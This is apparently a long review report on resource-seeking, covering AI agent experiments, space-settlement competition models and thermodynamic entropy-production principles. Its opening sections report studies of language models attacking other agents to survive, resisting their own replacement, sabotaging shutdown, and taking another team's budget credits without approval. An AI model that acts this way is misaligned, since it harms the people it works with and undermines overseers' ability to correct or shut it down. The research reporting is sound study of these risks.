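In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of runs and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of runs. The reported averages and spreads fit six runs per model, so 83 per cent means five runs out of six. Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attacks to one run in six but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged.

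Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When it led through deadly poison, three of those seven complied in only a third of runs, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

This behaviour isn't quite what instrumental convergence predicts. In the test without food, the agents had no assigned goal that survival could serve. In the poison test, the treasure lay beyond the poison, so an agent whose only goal was the treasure had nothing to gain by staying alive without crossing. Refusing to cross looks more like valuing survival for its own sake, or like imitating people who do.

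Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing. They may also have encouraged it through their instructions, in which they mentioned dying and killing, listed each agent's descendants and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A model could simply be continuing a survival story. Using milder words for killing made little difference in preliminary runs, but the rest of the story was unchanged.

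### The same decision from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for inconsistent decisions instead of asking them whether they wanted to survive. Each model decided whether to replace an installed AI system with a slightly better one, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same test scores both times. The researchers counted a model as biased if it chose to keep the installed system in the first role and replace it in the second.

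Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate of bias ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 models exceeded 40 per cent. Models brought up switching costs in the installed role that they dismissed in the other role. Reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen3-30B. The version that thinks at length before answering had a rate of 33 per cent, against 77 per cent for the version that doesn't.

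A model that favours whichever role it is given would show the same pattern. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders. One model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly sided as an outsider with the installed system when the gap in scores was small and with the replacement when it was large, so each role favoured its own side. But in the models with the highest rates, the installed role disagreed with the outsider much more than the replacement role did, which is some evidence of resistance to replacement in particular.

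Low rates are also ambiguous. In a version with real model names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any rival as its successor, including some with lower scores, so it may be consistent because it defers to other models in general.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 earlier studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability. The rating rests on two studies, both built around an acute crisis, and role-play or plain instruction-following could explain the results of either. Neither tested whether models gather resources.

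### Benchmarks of instrumental behaviour

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, makes the model more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on themes such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. Another model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning.

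Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to test one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at several stages of its training. After the model had learned to imitate examples, 25 per cent of its answers showed such reasoning. The figure rose to 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers, and to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. By the end, it had fallen to 12 per cent, or nine tasks.

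In this model at least, more training for success did not steadily increase instrumental reasoning. The peak is the least certain point, because two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of answers there, little better than chance, compared with 88 per cent at the end of training. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If the model reasoned at greater length late in training, part of the fall could come from responses that were cut off before the model reached an answer.

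Both of these benchmarks score what models write, whereas *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded what models did in seven realistic office tasks on a computer. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can cut services and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without approval. Ten models, tested under eight conditions, took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent).

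| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The two rows with a permitted shortcut provide the best evidence in this literature that models take a means because it is useful. Models almost never took the shortcut when it no longer helped, even though it was equally permitted. The agents also don't seem to have been looking for power, because they had tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases that a later audit confirmed.

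Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each, though this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

Unclear instructions probably inflated some earlier results. In a 2025 experiment, models often sabotaged their own shutdown during simple maths tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up that attributed much of the sabotage to instructions that left unclear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

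### Minds made from human text

Experiments like these can test one step of the decision-theoretic argument, that an agent with a goal will adopt a means because it serves that goal. They can do little to test convergence, which would require agents with different final goals. The office agents had seven different tasks, but each was trying to do what its user had asked.

Language models also have a common origin, because they learn from overlapping collections of human writing. In this writing, people want money, fear death and defend their homes. It also includes stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and essays by Omohundro and Bostrom explaining why they might. A model's self-protective behaviour may come from reasoning that survival is useful, or from imitating humans. Humans acquired this behaviour through evolution under competition, so if models imitated it, finding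 it in 23 of them is mostly further evidence about humans.

Correlations between models can greatly reduce the information they provide. If the tendencies of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, 23 models give about as much information about the average tendency of all possible minds as two independent ones.

Null results have a similar weakness. Developers train models to follow instructions and accept correction, so if a model never takes a forbidden shortcut, that may only show that the training worked. Omohundro's forecast allowed for such countermeasures. A better test would be to train many agents from scratch, without human text, on widely varied goals, and count how many gather resources that their goals do not mention.

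Generalising from models to civilisations requires even more extrapolation. A run in these experiments lasts at most a few hundred or a thousand moves, or one working task. None of the agents had to decide whether to store energy for a million years, and none had descendants who might reject its aims.

### One budget, many agents

Even if every agent wants more of a resource, a group of agents may not use it up efficiently. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for several people with teams in which each person had a separate agent. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent, and teams without messaging achieved 7 per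 cent. The single agent also did better than the messaging teams in the other three settings.

Greed explains little of this. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and low scores were associated with money spent on unfinished jobs. In another setting, agents placed group orders before they had seen one another's messages. When the software made them read the messages first, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without this change. Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a single agent. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

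GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank rivals' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Agents usually got more valuable work done in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. Unlike a successful settler, however, an agent that took more of the budget did not leave more copies of itself in the next run.

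## Models of competition and space settlement

Selection can spread a way of life that nobody planned and few would have chosen. This requires only that agents differ in their values, pass them on, and leave more successors if they gather more resources.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad. Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example of such competition. An acre fed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming communities grew and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced, yet after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

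The economist Robin Hanson applied the same reasoning to space in his essay *The Great Filter*. He argued that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to reproduce will eventually be outnumbered by those who spread faster.

### Growth and speed

Suppose a faction starts with a thousandth of a civilisation's resources, and its holdings grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's.

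| Time | Growth relative to the rest | Faction's share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 5,000 years | 148 times | 13% |
| 10,000 years | 22,000 times | 96% |

No one would notice such a small difference within a lifetime, but over a period about as long as the history of farming, it determines who owns nearly everything.

Differences in speed have a much smaller effect. Suppose two civilisations start at the same moment in separate, empty regions, and one spreads at 0.90 of the speed of light and the other at 0.99. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the faster one holds (0.99/0.90)³, or 1.33, times as much space, even after a billion years. However, a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light gets only 1/729 of the volume of one at nine-tenths, and one that stays at home gets almost nothing. Selection between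 civilisations therefore strongly favours fast expanders over slow ones, but only slightly favours the fastest of them.

Compounding growth can't continue for long in space. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that the number of settlers on a surface can grow at most with the square of time, because each settler takes up room and newcomers have to travel to the edge. In three dimensions the limit is the cube. After expanding at a steady speed for t years, a sphere grows in volume by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. If two factions each hold half of the sphere after 10,000 years, a faction that takes every new star will still outgrow the other by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. To grow faster than that, it would have to conquer its neighbour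 or get more out of the stars it already has.

Selection can still be strong, because all the new territory is at the edge. A civilisation that expands steadily for 10,000 years gains 99.9 per cent of its territory after year 1,000. A lineage that stays on the frontier throughout can therefore take most of the territory.

### Burning the cosmic commons

What it takes to stay on the frontier is the subject of a mathematical model by Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He treats space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A small craft called a seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. He assumes that:

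- colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony can act on its own;
- the wave of settlement has travelled long enough for selection to work;
- nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it;
- technology has stopped improving, and nothing travels faster than light.

The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

G = R/(C × A)

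where R is the resources the colony has available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer increases R, while flying farther increases A. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier G equals 1, so on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

For example, two clans might send out seeds that fly ten light-years at half the speed of light, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of surviving. The patient clan builds for 100 years at each star and launches 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive. The hasty clan builds for 50 years and launches 100 seeds, of which one survives. Including the 20-year flight, each step takes the patient clan 120 years and the hasty clan 70. After 8,400 years the patient clan has far more descendants, but it has travelled only 700 light-years, while the hasty clan has travelled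 1,200. As long as G is above 1, some colonists can give up part of their growth for speed and pull ahead, so a frontier colony that spends resources on anything else falls behind.

Tougher seeds also have an advantage in the model. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. Where colonists at the frontier would need to launch a trillion ordinary seeds, a million seeds that are twice as tough would be enough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. They would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed that halved the danger.

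Bad luck will make many colonists fall behind. If they keep their ancestors' values, they will go on chasing the frontier instead of settling down, and will ignore resources that support only slow growth. Collecting nearly all of a star's light, for example, may take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. So even in this model of ruthless competition, civilisations use whatever helps them to move on quickly and may leave most of the rest, rather than using up free energy as fast as physics allows.

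### Behind the frontier

In March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said it would take a model to find out. The question matters because most of the territory is in the interior. In a settled sphere 50,000 light-years in radius, a frontier zone 1,000 light-years deep holds only 6 per cent of the volume.

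Ten years later, Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave the interior a larger role. A colony can occasionally leave behind a tiny fraction of its resources for colonists who want to stay put and still remain competitive for a long time, because selection works only weakly against this. Hanson also assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with fewer resources than an invasion would take. The first people to stay can then hold a region indefinitely, and their reasons for staying may be fairly arbitrary.

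The model therefore predicts how the racers behave much better than how the inhabitants of the settled regions behind them will live. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what competition might eliminate. He contrasted agents that spend some of their resources on things like play, art and friendship with agents that put everything into multiplying. Some human pastimes may have evolved because they show off a person's abilities, much as a peacock's tail does. Minds that can inspect one another directly might not need such displays. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, minds running on computers replace their own faculties with more efficient modules until none of the minds is conscious.

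Bostrom described a possibility and did not estimate how fast it would happen. The speed depends on how much the pastimes slow growth. If they lower the annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, those who give them up will be only about 10 per cent ahead after a century, which leaves plenty of time to intervene, but after 10,000 years it would probably be too late.

### Selection within and between civilisations

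*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) generalises Hanson's idea. Buhler calls values "grabby" if they lead their holders to settle and use more territory than others do. This report calls them expansionist. The thesis is that, other things being equal, such values will be more common among the civilisations that control the most resources. Buhler calls this trivially true and says the open question is how strong the effect is.

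Buhler distinguishes two kinds of selection for expansionist values: selection within a civilisation, where the most expansionist factions come to control the most resources, and selection between civilisations, where the most expansionist ones get the most territory. He expects selection within civilisations to matter far more, unless value lock-in comes early. After lock-in, competition and persuasion can no longer change the values that govern a civilisation, so if it happens before expansionist factions have had time to win, only selection between civilisations remains.

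One commenter on the post judged selection between civilisations "extremely weak" and selection within them "fairly weak". The commenter wrote that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically so, and that a government takeover of the AI projects might reverse the trend. Strong selection, in the commenter's view, would need many diverse agents competing over a long period. Buhler replied that a race to settle space hasn't begun, so its effects can't be visible yet. He imagined one faction that wants to expand at any cost and another that wants to expand only safely. If they raced, the reckless faction would probably win. If the cautious faction joined the reckless project to make it safer, it would slow the project down and gradually lose its influence.

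Buhler's reply explains why weak selection today tells us little about selection later. Assadi makes a similar point about modern countries, which keep many practices that seem to disadvantage them, such as restrictions on nuclear power. Technology may be changing too quickly for competition to eliminate these practices, but competition will have more time to do so if technology eventually stops improving. Neither argument shows that the race will last long enough, or that its factions will differ enough, for selection to be strong.

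Another commenter thought that the speed of travel was crucial. If very efficient propulsion is possible, even slightly expansionist civilisations will spread at nearly the speed of light, and the most expansionist can hardly spread faster. The comparison of 0.90 and 0.99 supports this. Selection between civilisations can eliminate a strong preference for staying at home, but it can do little to favour a civilisation that loves expansion over one that merely finds it useful.

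### Settling first and enjoying it later

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that even a civilisation that wants only to expand would have little advantage over a patient one with richer aims. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people leading happy and interesting lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can send out the same probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to start creating those lives once there is nothing left to settle.

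A probe has to carry designs for industry, star maps and an AI to run everything, so this instruction would add relatively little data and might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, it would arrive about four days late. If chance events shifted each arrival by about a year, the Eudaimonians would still arrive first in 49.7 per cent of races.

A tiny speed handicap would not let one civilisation surround another, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond roughly 15 billion light-years out of reach. If two civilisations started ten light-years apart and one expanded a trillionth more slowly, the faster one would have to travel about ten trillion light-years to surround the other. In an infinite universe without that limit, the faster civilisation would eventually do so, and even a small handicap could be fatal.

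Shulman also expected computers to resist changes to their goals much better than animals resist mutation, because computers can keep several copies of their instructions and correct any errors.

If Shulman is right, instrumental convergence weakens selection, because agents with very different final values all settle space as fast as they can, leaving few differences in behaviour for selection to act on. The choice argument and the competition argument then both predict expansion, but adding them together would count much of the same effect twice. Convergence would also preserve a variety of aims, because settlers could keep their original ones and act on them later.

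Hanson pointed out in reply to Shulman that the argument requires the Eudaimonians to be patient. They must compete as hard as everyone else at first, hold a large part of the early frontier, and then switch to their real aims only when they are too far behind to affect the race. Buhler describes Shulman's argument as thought-provoking but "far from unassailable".

One weak point is the assumption that both sides will make the same sacrifices. Suppose that burning a galaxy makes the next probe 1 per cent faster. The Locusts would burn it, but the Eudaimonians have other uses for it. Over ten billion light-years, a 1 per cent difference in speed amounts to a delay of about 100 million years, which the slower side is unlikely to make up by luck. The two sides couldn't easily agree to stop burning galaxies either, because the Locusts have no other use for them.

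So much depends on how much speed extra resources can buy. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated this for civilisations that can convert matter perfectly into energy. If a civilisation turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Probes at 0.90 of light speed use 44 per cent of the matter for their own bodies, and probes at 0.99 only 14 per cent. The faster civilisation therefore gets about a third as many probes from the same matter, before allowing for the fuel they need to slow down. At higher speeds, dust and radiation become more dangerous. Extra matter can pay for heavier shields, but the gains in speed keep shrinking as probes approach the speed of light.

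Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion takes a very small share of the resources it brings within reach. He also finds that fast settlement doesn't need Hanson's many short hops. Probes can cross intergalactic distances in one voyage, so there are fewer generations in which selection can act.

His calculations still support gathering resources early. In one example, two groups race to a place 200 light-years away. The stronger group begins with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, travels at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group can reach only 0.55 of light speed and would take 361 years. But if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It loses if it collects for less than 7 years or more than 40. The stronger group could have won by using the same strategy.

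Sandberg expects a race to consume almost any amount of resources in one case, when rivals have reached the speed limit and each may launch huge numbers of unreliable probes in the hope that one arrives first. Shulman's patient settlers would then face the same waste as everyone else, unless they could agree with their rivals to stop.

### What could stop selection

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is certain to prevail without any of them, then

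P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of working gets at least a 12.5 per cent chance that competition takes over, and someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance gets 0.8 per cent. The formula assumes that competition takes over if every safeguard fails. It might not, either because everyone behaves alike or because competition ends before the differences have had time to grow.

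A world government could ban practices that people don't want but that give a competitive advantage. Bostrom favoured this solution in 2004, and his term "singleton" includes a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship. Hanson (2003) argued that without unified control over the universe, nothing can control evolution in the long run. A world government would have to act early. Hanson noted in 2008 that while the economy around Earth is still growing fast, richer and more advanced forces can catch up with colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, rebels with a good lead may be permanently out of reach.

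Cooperation has the same deadline, but it doesn't require a single ruler. Civilisations could divide property rights to the stars among themselves before anyone leaves, which would remove the main reason to hurry. Hanson assumed that no one could enforce such rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Assadi discusses robots that rivals would build together to enforce their treaties, but it may be hard to trust a jointly built machine. In a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament, entrants had to write inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a fake.

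Strong defence allows communities to ignore their competitors. Distance protected some island hunter-gatherers from farmers until ocean-going ships arrived. Sandberg thinks that space may favour defenders, because they can destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. This threat would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources. Assadi treats Shulman's argument as a case of strong defence, since patient settlers benefit only if nobody can take what they have gained.

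Value lock-in can stop selection within a civilisation, but it has to be very reliable. Suppose settlers establish ten billion colonies, one for each star in a galaxy by Sandberg's rough count, and each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with values different from its founders'. About 10,000 colonies would then have different values. Most of the changes may be harmless, but if even one produces a faster lineage with room to spread, selection can begin again. To expect fewer than one changed colony, the chance must be below one in ten billion. Error correction might achieve that for accidental copying errors, but it would not help if colonists rewrote their own values on purpose.

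Lock-in doesn't necessarily produce peaceful or modest civilisations either. If the founders were expansionist, their descendants will be too, but because their values don't change, they won't become more expansionist than the most expansionist founders.

### Rivals that nobody has met

All these safeguards concern known competitors. Tyler has argued online that fear of unknown aliens would push a civilisation towards universal instrumental values much as real competition would. He warned that a civilisation too absorbed in happiness might fall prey to fitter aliens, and thought people should give up some of what they value now rather than risk losing much more later. Another participant asked what the point was of filling the future with preparations if people never got round to the things they wanted. Tyler agreed that this would be pointless and that the size of the risk was hard to judge.

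Fear works through choice, so its effect depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of meeting a hostile civilisation that would take everything, and preparing for it would give an even chance of survival. A civilisation that doesn't prepare keeps on average 90 per cent of what it values. One that spends a fraction c of its resources on preparation keeps 95 per cent of the remainder:

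(1 − c) × 0.95

Preparing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 5 per cent of the civilisation's resources. If the enemy were certain to come, preparing would be worthwhile at almost any level short of using everything. So a feared rival is a much weaker reason to prepare than a real one, unless the civilisation thinks the rival very likely. Expanding as a precaution can still use few resources overall, because new territory may replace those used to settle it.

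Some astronomers expected selection to favour restraint instead. Hanson reports that in 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they invent apocalyptic weapons. The survivors would have learned to live with others and would be the least likely to build empires. Sagan and Newman recognised that every state and every individual in such a civilisation would have to be peaceful. That condition is demanding, and a civilisation might also expand without violence.

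*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* gives a different reason for restraint. Additional resources bring diminishing benefits, so cooperative societies would need a good reason to do something as disruptive as harnessing a whole galaxy. This could well be true of most old civilisations, but it doesn't answer the selection argument, which requires only a few exceptions that keep expanding.

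*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues against any theory in which all advanced civilisations stay at home. Even if most do, a minority may expand to keep backups of their knowledge, study other stars or protect themselves against disaster, and one old civilisation could seed a large region over millions of years. The paper also argues that these settlers could spread without using much energy, leaving planets intact and taking only a small fraction of the resources around each star.

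## Thermodynamic theory: does nature favour the fastest dissipation?

The second law of thermodynamics does not set how fast entropy must rise, but some writers try to derive a rate from it. Like Tyler, they point out that high-entropy arrangements vastly outnumber low-entropy ones, and they conclude that a system should move towards them as fast as possible. Bruers, in *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*, calls this argument fallacious. The system may have no direct route to those arrangements, however many there are. And if its laws of motion are deterministic, only one path leads from its starting point, so it cannot take a faster one.

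A principle about speed therefore has to specify what stays constant and what can vary. In the table, a "force" is a difference that drives a flow, as a voltage drives a current. Entropy production is the sum of each force multiplied by its flow. Hans Ziegler worked on the mechanics of materials. Rod Swenson proposed his law in the late 1980s.

| Principle | What it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
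| Lotka's maximum energy flux (1922) | The greatest flow of available energy through living things | Natural selection, varied organisms, and unused energy and matter |
| Prigogine's minimum entropy production | The lowest entropy production | Flows proportional to forces, with some forces or flows constant |
| Ziegler's maximum entropy production | The highest entropy production | Constant forces, and a known link between flows and dissipation |
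| Swenson's law of maximum entropy production | The fastest removal of a difference in temperature, pressure or concentration | Several available paths |
| Dewar's maximum entropy production (2003, 2005) | The highest entropy production | Probabilities of whole histories, worked out from limited information |

### What Lotka wrote

Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, wrote about the flow of available energy, not about entropy production as Tyler supposed. He argued that an organism able to tap an unused source of energy can multiply without taking anything from its rivals, and that natural selection will preserve such an organism, increasing the total flow of energy through the living world.

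He gave the example of American farming, which then produced enough food for about 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest them twice a year, they could feed twice as many people without having more crops in the fields at any one time. The flow of energy through the crops and the people would double.

Lotka attached conditions to this. The flow rises only while unused energy and matter remain, and when energy is scarce the most economical organism has the advantage. Selection can also work only on the variants that arise. He thought organisms able to raise the flow would probably appear sooner or later, but he did not claim to have proved it. He also did not specify what "compatible with the constraints" meant in his principle.

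Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, goes further and says the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does require every organism to have a source of energy, but whether the organism with the most energy leaves the most offspring depends on how it uses that energy.

Lotka discussed entropy mainly in an addendum. Professor Johnstone had argued that life slows the rise of entropy, because plants store sunlight and selection removes wasteful habits in animals. Lotka replied that the first animals in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation. He did not think the two views were essentially incompatible.

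More energy flowing through organisms does not necessarily mean more entropy production overall. If a farmer plants wheat on dark, bare soil, the energy flow through living things rises from almost nothing, but the field as a whole may dissipate no more sunlight than before, because the bare soil was already turning sunlight into heat. According to *What did Lotka really say?*, Lotka's principle can be restated in terms of entropy production only under rather strict extra conditions.

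### Three amperes and two resistors

Prigogine's principle applies near equilibrium, where flows are proportional to forces. Ohm's law is the standard example. Suppose a current of 3 amperes reaches a fork, where one branch has a resistance of 1 ohm and the other 2 ohms. If J amperes take the 1-ohm branch, the heat given off in watts is

P = J² + 2(3 − J)²

Splitting the current evenly would produce 6.75 watts of heat, and sending it all through the 1-ohm branch would produce 9. The minimum is 6 watts, with 2 amperes in the 1-ohm branch and 1 ampere in the other. Real currents divide this way because both branches then have the same voltage, 2 volts. At 300 kelvin, 6 watts of heat correspond to an entropy production of 0.02 watts per kelvin.

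A 2-volt battery connected to the same resistors keeps the voltage constant and lets the total current vary. Among all the pairs of currents for which the heat given off equals the power from the battery, the *highest* heat is 6 watts, again with 2 amperes in the 1-ohm branch and 1 ampere in the 2-ohm branch. With 2 amperes in the 1-ohm branch and none in the other, the heat is 4 watts. With 1 ampere in the 2-ohm branch and none in the other, it is 2 watts.

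So the same currents in the same resistors give a minimum in one comparison and a maximum in the other. Neither result explains why the currents divide as they do, which follows from the resistances, Ohm's law and the conservation of charge and energy.

The minimum can describe how a real circuit changes. Bruers uses two resistors in series, each with a capacitor in parallel. If a 3-volt battery supplies them and the circuit starts with 2 volts across the 1-ohm resistor and 1 volt across the 2-ohm resistor, the resistors initially give off 4.5 watts of heat. Charge then moves until the voltages are 1 and 2 volts respectively, and the heat falls steadily to 3 watts. The alternatives in the maximum calculation, by contrast, are imaginary, because no ordinary resistor has 2 volts across it and no current through it.

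Polettini (2013), in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*, concludes that currents do not "tend to" maximise entropy production. In a network with constant resistances and constant external forces, entropy production falls as the currents settle. He allows that it could rise over time if the material's response to the same forces changed.

Even then, the direction would depend on what was held constant. Halving both resistances at the fork doubles the heat to 12 watts if the battery keeps the voltage at 2 volts, but halves it to 3 watts if the total current stays at 3 amperes. Sunlight reaches a planet as a nearly constant flow, whereas many laboratory experiments keep a temperature difference constant, so a system's behaviour in one situation does not reliably predict its behaviour in the other.

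### Which part of the system?

The version of the principle with the best record, mainly in climate models, maximises entropy production in only one part of a system. Bruers explains it with a resistor of known resistance in series with a part that can adjust itself. The table gives the results for a 12-volt battery and a known resistance of 2 ohms.

| Resistance of the adjustable part | Current | Heat in that part | Heat in the whole circuit |
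|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ohms | 2 amperes | 16 watts | 24 watts |
| 2 ohms | 3 amperes | 18 watts | 36 watts |
| 1 ohm | 4 amperes | 16 watts | 48 watts |
| 0 ohms | 6 amperes | 0 watts | 72 watts |

The adjustable part's resistance will settle at 2 ohms if it maximises its own heat, but will fall to zero if it maximises the heat of the whole circuit. Any prediction therefore depends on which heat one counts, and there is no accepted rule for choosing. The same problem arises with a civilisation that captures starlight. Its own machines dissipate more as it grows, but some of the light would have become waste heat anyway when it struck dust or rock.

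An ordinary resistor doesn't adjust itself. Bruers thought that perhaps the biggest challenge for the theory was to find a non-trivial model in which a system settles at this kind of maximum. Polettini tried for a long time, without success, to draw boundaries inside simple networks so that the actual currents would maximise entropy production in the enclosed part.

### Swenson's law and the heated pan

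According to Swenson's law, a system takes the available paths that remove a difference fastest. Swenson uses the law to explain why order arises, since ordered flows can produce entropy faster than disordered ones.

A pan of liquid heated from below seems to support this. When the temperature difference is small, heat passes upwards by conduction. Above a critical difference, the liquid begins to turn over in regular rolls, which carry the heat faster.

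With stronger heating, the pattern changes again, from straight rolls to wavy ones. Bruers cites a 1987 study by Clever and Busse in which the stable wavy rolls carried less heat than the unstable straight ones, so the change slowed dissipation.

The straight rolls are still a solution of the equations for the fluid, and they disappear only because small disturbances grow. Swenson's law applies only to available paths, so it could be defended by saying that the straight rolls were no longer available. But the law would then be nearly circular, because "available" would mean little more than "taken by the system".

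### Dewar's derivation

Dewar tried to derive maximum entropy production from a method developed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which assigns probabilities that fit what we know and are otherwise spread as evenly as possible. For instance, if all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the method gives a six a probability of about 35 per cent and a one about 5 per cent.

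Dewar applied this to whole histories of a system. His 2005 argument had four main steps:

1. Use Jaynes's method to assign a probability to every history, given the average flows.
2. Show that any flow is more likely than its exact reverse, by a factor that grows exponentially with the entropy it produces.
3. Approximate the probabilities of different flows by a bell curve around the average flow.
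4. Combine the second and third steps to get a formula linking forces to flows, and derive maximum entropy production from it.

*Comments on a derivation and application of the "maximum entropy production" principle* (Grinstein and Linsker, 2007) identifies an error in the last two steps of Dewar's proof. A bell curve is accurate only for flows close to the average, but the second step compares each flow with its reverse. Both can be close to the average only if the average is near zero, and so the system is near equilibrium. The proof therefore fails far from equilibrium, where Dewar wanted to apply it.

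They illustrated the error with a model in which a small amount of material moves either left or right at each of many steps. The net flow is the share of steps to the right minus the share to the left. Their formulas give these values for the force, in units that make the two columns comparable:

| Share of steps to the right | Net flow | Exact force | Force from Dewar's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
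| 55% | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.667 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.472 | 4.737 |

Dewar's formula is off by less than 1 per cent for the weak flow, but it gives more than three times the correct force for the strongest.

Grinstein and Linsker also rejected Dewar's 2003 explanation of self-organised criticality, which is the tendency of some slowly driven systems, such as a sandpile fed grain by grain, to have avalanches of all sizes. His result depended on leaving out some terms of an equation, and it no longer held when Grinstein and Linsker restored them. They showed only that Dewar hadn't proved maximum entropy production far from equilibrium, so the principle could still be true there.

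Jaynes's method also maximises a different kind of entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over possible histories. Polettini points out that this entropy has nothing to do with the entropy a system produces.

### Ziegler's principle and two pipes

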